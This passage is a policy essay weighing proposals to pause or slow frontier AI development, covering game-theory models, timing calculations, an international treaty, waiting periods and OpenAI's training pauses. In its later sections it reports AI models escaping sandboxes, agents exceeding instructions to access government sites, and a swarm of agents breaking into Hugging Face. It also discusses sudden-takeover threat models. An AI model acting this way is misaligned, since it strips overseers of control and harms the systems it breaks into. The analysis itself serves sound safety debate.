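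A commenter at AI Impacts replied that AI may be different because its bottleneck might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. The argument about demand is also weaker for a pause that covers only training, because companies could keep selling their existing models and would keep buying chips to run them. The historical record is a good reason not to expect a jump by default, but a ban on training alone, with a fixed end date, is the kind of pause most likely to produce one.

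A pause can lower the risk even if a rapid catch-up follows. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the early models are fairly safe to keep in use and the developer later spends less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about 13 months raises the risk instead. But the calculation assumes that doubling the speed of progress doesn't make each step forward more dangerous. People who fear a sudden takeover believe it does, so the result should not reassure them much.

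A limit on automated research could also end in a jump, as Christiano warned. Suppose an abrupt end to the limit moved five points of probability from the shared scenario to the sudden one in the second row of the example. The saving would fall from 5.6 points to 3.9, barely more than the saving from limiting agents.

Growing stocks of chips also make cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that secretly resumes development during a joint pause. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of growth in compute, it would need less than six, even though the gap in capability would be the same. The other side therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and in Gan's example a voluntary pause stops being workable after about 19 months. Cheaper monitoring would keep the pause workable for longer.

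### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace's views suggest that support for delay need not depend on the sudden scenario. In 2018 she had found no argument for a sudden jump very compelling, but in 2022 she tentatively thought that people should probably try to slow some AI research.

Grace argues that people stop valuable technologies all the time, contrary to a common objection, and lists human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power among those held back by concern about safety or ethics. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it would hold for a technology with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it and obvious military uses.

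Another objection is that a country or company that slows down will lose the race. Grace analyses this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit to build a powerful AI. If only one builds and all goes well, the builder takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, a disaster happens with probability *p*, and both players lose 10 units.

If the other player holds back, building is worth

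9 × (1 − p) − 11 × p = 9 − 20p

and holding back is worth 0, so building pays only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building pays if *p* is below 90%. Grace works through the case of *p* = 50%, where each player does best by copying the other. With a much lower *p* it becomes an ordinary arms race, and with a much higher one nobody has any reason to build.

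The payoffs are made up, but the game shows another way the probability of disaster matters. If two governments both believed an uncontrolled takeover was likely, each would want to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If one put the risk at 10%, it would build regardless of what the other did. Persuading rivals of the danger may therefore do more than any promise, but it could be hard because they may see different evidence.

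Grace also tried a model in which two developers divide their effort between speed and safety. In one version, an unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and one developer put all its effort into speed. The other developer's best choice was still to put everything into safety, because half the benefit of its safety work passed to the rival, who was then likely to win with a safer system. Grace doesn't think these models describe reality well, but uses them to show that the case for racing is far from obvious.

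She thinks even a short delay would be valuable. A one-year delay gives safety researchers another year of work, and public opinion or relations between countries may change in that time. She also thinks regulators don't need to understand AI well to slow it down, since clumsy rules slow industries by accident every day. That may be true of the overall pace, but the worked example suggests that it matters a good deal which part of AI work a clumsy rule slows.

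### From a full halt to no delay

Yudkowsky and Soares want the broadest halt, which Bostrom (2026) describes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Banning research makes sense if one good idea could set off a takeover, or if better algorithms would soon let small projects do what only large ones can do now. It also makes the ban far more intrusive, because governments would have to monitor what researchers study and publish as well as what data centres do. The ban is hard to justify unless the probability of catastrophe is high, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is.

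In *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting only some systems. He thinks the worst risks come from AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car acts by itself but does only one job. A very capable system that only answers questions can't do much on its own, and a weak personal assistant may be general and autonomous without being dangerous. Aguirre would let developers keep building all of these.

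He proposes two kinds of limit. One is a hard cap on compute, starting at 10^27 calculations in total for training and running a model, and 10^20 calculations per second while it runs. By his figures, the per-second cap corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No AI system had reached the total cap when he proposed it in 2025. Chips could enforce the caps themselves, for example by refusing to connect to chips outside an approved group or by stopping when a licence runs out.

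The other limit is legal. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre expects most companies would then choose not to build the dangerous combination. Regulators would later add licences, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems.

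Selective limits suit a range of probabilities better than a full halt does, because they restrict agents as well as the most powerful models. Aguirre admits that the caps will become less effective as hardware and algorithms improve. The basic idea also has a gap, because an AI that was good only at AI research would be narrow but could still drive an intelligence explosion. He would separately ban AI that can improve itself autonomously. Liability would help against a sudden takeover only to the extent that it deters companies beforehand, because no courts would remain to hear lawsuits afterwards.

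Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is almost the opposite of halting training. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the system to test. AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when capable AI can help with safety work. This plan suits a world in which systems stay under control until their developers release them. In a sudden takeover, the AI might escape during the pause, and the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests.

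Others would speed up defences without changing the pace of AI development. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating now while they build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to a call by AI company employees for governments to pace AI development. They accept that AI research is rapidly becoming more automated but have doubts about how much this will speed up progress, so they look for policies that governments are unlikely to regret. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people should also prepare for new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and other upheavals that could come even if AI stays under control.

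Defences are useful in all three scenarios, but least useful in a sudden takeover, because only those already in place can help. Securing the world's computers years earlier might have stopped the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, but waiting until the danger was clear would have been too late.

One argument against any delay starts from the fear of a sudden jump. Grace lists the possibility that progress stays smooth if people build what they can as soon as they can, which makes it harder for one group to get far ahead. On this view, a high probability of sudden takeover could be a reason to hurry. The argument depends on overhangs being common after a pause, and the historical search gives it little support. The more common argument against delay is that people will die while we wait.

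### Insurance against a small chance

Even someone who thinks a sudden takeover is very unlikely might want to guard against it, as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Hanson put the probability of one version at much less than 1%. If the probability were 0.5% and a takeover killed everyone, the expected loss would be 40 million of the 8 billion people alive, and far more counting the people who would otherwise have lived later.

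The usual reply is that delaying AI work as insurance also has drawbacks, and that the size of a risk doesn't show how much a given delay would reduce it. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more people now living than would die because of it.

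Whether a delay passes this test depends on the probability of the scenario it prevents. In the worked example, limiting automated research lowered the risk in the sudden scenario by 24 percentage points. If that were its only benefit, and if every catastrophe meant extinction, a one-year delay would pass the test if the sudden scenario had a probability of at least about 3%, but not if the probability were 0.5%. But limiting research also helps in the shared scenario, so the delay could pass even at 0.5%.

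Bostrom goes further by counting years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching at once then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching, provided that

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would be about 33%.

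That figure compares launching now with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay is often a few years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and falls slowly. His calculation also gives no weight to future generations. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that leaving them out is the correct stance, and that it may be one component of a more plausible view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. *Keep The Future Human* argues that waiting has an enormous advantage, because almost everyone will still get the benefits later, while a fatal mistake is permanent. People who die in the meantime will miss those benefits, which Aguirre acknowledges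 is a real loss.

Counting future generations doesn't justify waiting forever either, because other disasters could end civilisation during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the risk from AI. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than that year's background risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the background risk is 0.2% a year and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to about 2%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept, and noted that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more.

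Competition limits how long a country can delay AI work as a precaution against takeover. AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would catch up in about a year, since much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. A country acting alone could therefore delay for about a year before losing its lead, and a much longer delay would require an agreement between rivals. A limit that rivals ignore may also leave the most careless developer in front, in which case people would give up the benefits of the delayed work without becoming any safer.

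The insurance argument is a good reason not to ignore a small probability, but it applies to every scenario that could end in permanent disaster, not only a sudden takeover. It is most convincing for limits that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, such as the nine-month rule for models that do AI research. It is much less convincing for a worldwide ban on research, which would do roughly the same harm whether or not a takeover was likely.

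## Delays proposed and tried

The US government, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some AI work for weeks at a time in 2026. Proposals for longer delays range from a 60-day wait between models to a halt that could last decades. Almost none of these proposals depend on one system surpassing all its rivals.

### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed the longest halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Governments might lift the halt once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed on which methods work, which could take decades.

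The coalition would sort training runs by the total number of calculations they use:

- Above 10^24, it would prohibit them.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, developers could do as they liked.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. People could keep using existing models.

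Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. A hidden group of 16 would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, if each chip did about 10^15 calculations per second, the rate implied by Aguirre's figures. But better algorithms would let the same chips achieve more each year, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms too. They also worry about sudden advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

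They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also make sure permitted training runs used only approved methods. New algorithms would not pile up during the halt, so lifting it would release a smaller overhang than lifting a ban on training alone. If a country broke the rules openly, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go further.

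Scher and colleagues expect that AI able to do AI research could lead to vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years. They picture a race among several companies and countries, any one of which could cause the disaster, so their argument doesn't require the gains in capability to stay with one project. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt they propose.

No government has adopted the treaty, and its authors acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. When they first published it in November 2025, they wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate much of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more invasive. AI now does enough of Anthropic's research that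 this point may be close.

### Slowing down until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen were among its six authors. According to Axios' *First look*, they want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of in a single year. Companies would disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

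Unlike the treaty, this plan lets developers keep making progress. Its authors fear a secret race, loss of control, and power concentrated in a few companies and countries. Kokotajlo had earlier argued that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. A slower pace would make that less likely, because a two-month lead would then amount to much less progress.

The two governments have made no such deal. In December, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) set out what the group would do in the meantime. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate either the 2040 plan or the treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

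### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could work together against instructions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

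Of the dangers behind these proposals, this one is closest to Yudkowsky's 2008 story, since agents from one project would seize computers around the world. But a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would still be far from controlling the world. Amodei also didn't assume that only one company could produce such a swarm, and he asked every leading developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

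His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help with this, because competition between the companies makes some kinds of coordination legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

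Amodei stressed that "pacing" doesn't mean halting training. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since started working with outside evaluators, but it did not announce a limit on its own pace until 30 November.

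### Waiting periods and speed limits

On that day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment and will wait 14 days. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

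A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. If every model has to wait 14 days, and each model helps to build the next, a company can't produce more than 26 generations in a year. The wait would make a six-month generation only 8% longer, but it would double a two-week one. The rule would therefore slow development only slightly at the pace of 2026, and much more in the sort of intelligence explosion that could lead to a sudden takeover. But that is also when the company would gain the most by breaking it. The rule restricts what staff do with a new model, so it would not stop a model that acted on its own.

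In the meantime, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is usually only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

Lifland looked at an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research. The recommended 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures all come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent evidence. All are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

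Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each.

Ord lists other ways to restrict recursive self-improvement, including monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches. He doesn't say how long any pause should last. Legislators, the industry or individual companies could adopt these restrictions. The 22 researchers who warned governments in September also recommended preparing limits on how fast capabilities may grow.

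A monthly limit on capability gains could use a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit of half a point a month would slow progress to 6 points a year, the pace before September 2024. A looser limit, set just above the current pace of 14 points a year, would have no effect unless progress sped up further, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion is coming would have little reason to object. Dangerous skills such as hacking would need separate limits.

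### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its most advanced training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, and the company moved resources to safety. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the pause covered some reinforcement learning and would last two weeks.

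OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions and that some had accessed government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). During the pause, it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI was not satisfied with how well the model avoided unauthorised behaviour.

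On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on the framework three days before training resumed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the changes made by then. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These improvements address the failures that led to the pauses. But OpenAI set the condition for resuming and also decided when that condition was met. Since "additional safeguards" could mean almost anything,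 outsiders could not tell whether 1 October was too early to resume.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the current pace of progress, OpenAI would have lost only about one point on Epoch's index even if all its progress had stopped during them. By mid-November it was level with Anthropic again. A leading company can evidently stop some training for a few weeks and keep its position, but this is only slight evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

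### The June order and the bills in Congress

The US Commerce Department also made Anthropic take Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline in June, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), which adds that Mythos later returned in a limited form with more safeguards. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the department acted on 12 June, using export controls, and that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

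The order shows that a government can withdraw a leading model quickly without a new law. However, it applied to models that Anthropic had already trained and released. In a sudden takeover, the system might act before its developer released it.

In September, according to Axios, Congress was considering a permanent ban on superintelligence, as well as the Stop Rogue AI Act, the AI Guardrails Act and the Secure AI Development Act. The United States still had no mandatory national rules for AI companies.

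Any bill restricting automated AI research would have to define it. The Associated Press's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. A ban on only fully autonomous improvement would not yet cover anything, while a ban on any use of AI to improve models would cover coding assistants that engineers have relied on for years.

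Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it restricts only the newest model. Auditors would still have to decide which uses count as improving future models. For example, if the new model fixed a fault in the company's software, the company's next training run might be faster.

### What each delay acts on

| Delay | What it restricts | Length | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
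| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research on algorithms | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the US and China |
| AI Futures Project's plan | The pace of development as a whole | Until 2040 | The US and China |
| Amodei's speed limit | Automated AI research | 60 to 90 days per model | A government agency |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Automated AI research | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
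| Anthropic's postponement | Pretraining of one model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Ord's options | Recursive self-improvement | Not specified | Governments, the industry or companies |
| OpenAI's pauses | Frontier training | Two weeks, then 11 days | OpenAI |
| June order | Use of two released models | 19 days | US Commerce Department |

The treaty and the 2040 plan assume a fast race among several developers. Amodei describes acceleration across the industry, although the swarm he fears would come from one project. Ord lists a single winner as one danger among several. The OpenAI pauses were a response to agents that had already broken their instructions, and the June order concerned models already in use.

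People who consider a sudden takeover almost impossible can therefore support any of these delays. Those who fear it most have less reason to be satisfied with what companies and governments have done, because OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong and the Commerce Department acted after release. Among the measures now in force, only Anthropic's waiting period restricts the feedback loop in advance, and Anthropic can drop it at any time.

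### China, inspections and the companies in front

The most common objection is that whoever slows down will lose to a rival. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and so ask governments and competitors to impose restraint on everyone. Similarly, The Journal reported in June that Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, the others would race ahead.

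The objection is more serious for longer delays. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A rule that delays work by a few weeks would use up little of a six-month American lead, while a pause of several years would outlast it.

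Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

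Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, competition with China is a reason to negotiate a long delay rather than give up on one. Nobody knows how long the necessary safety research would take, and neither side of this exchange offers much evidence.

An agreement also needs verification. Large groups of chips are fairly easy to find because they are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a few suppliers, but research on algorithms is easier to hide. Scher and colleagues would combine several imperfect methods and let the United States and China each run its own checks, since neither would trust the other's.

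They also admit that leaving the chips in place would let a country that abandoned the treaty act before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would then lose the AI they already use, so the treaty would leave the chips in place despite the greater risk.

Amodei relies on evaluators who work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. These evaluators could see whether a company used a new model during its waiting period, which an outsider could hardly detect. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show the weakness of voluntary access. A law could give evaluators the right to publish their conclusions or report them to a regulator.

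Another objection is that the leading companies would write rules that suit them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

Part of the reply is that Amodei asks for legislation that would bind Anthropic too. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Scher and colleagues answer a related worry, that their treaty would give governments too much power. They argue that without the treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence that obeyed its owners.

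Different rules would benefit different companies. The treaty would let companies keep selling their existing models but stop anyone from training better ones, so today's leaders might stay in front for decades. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models would slow the leader and let rivals with weaker models carry on.
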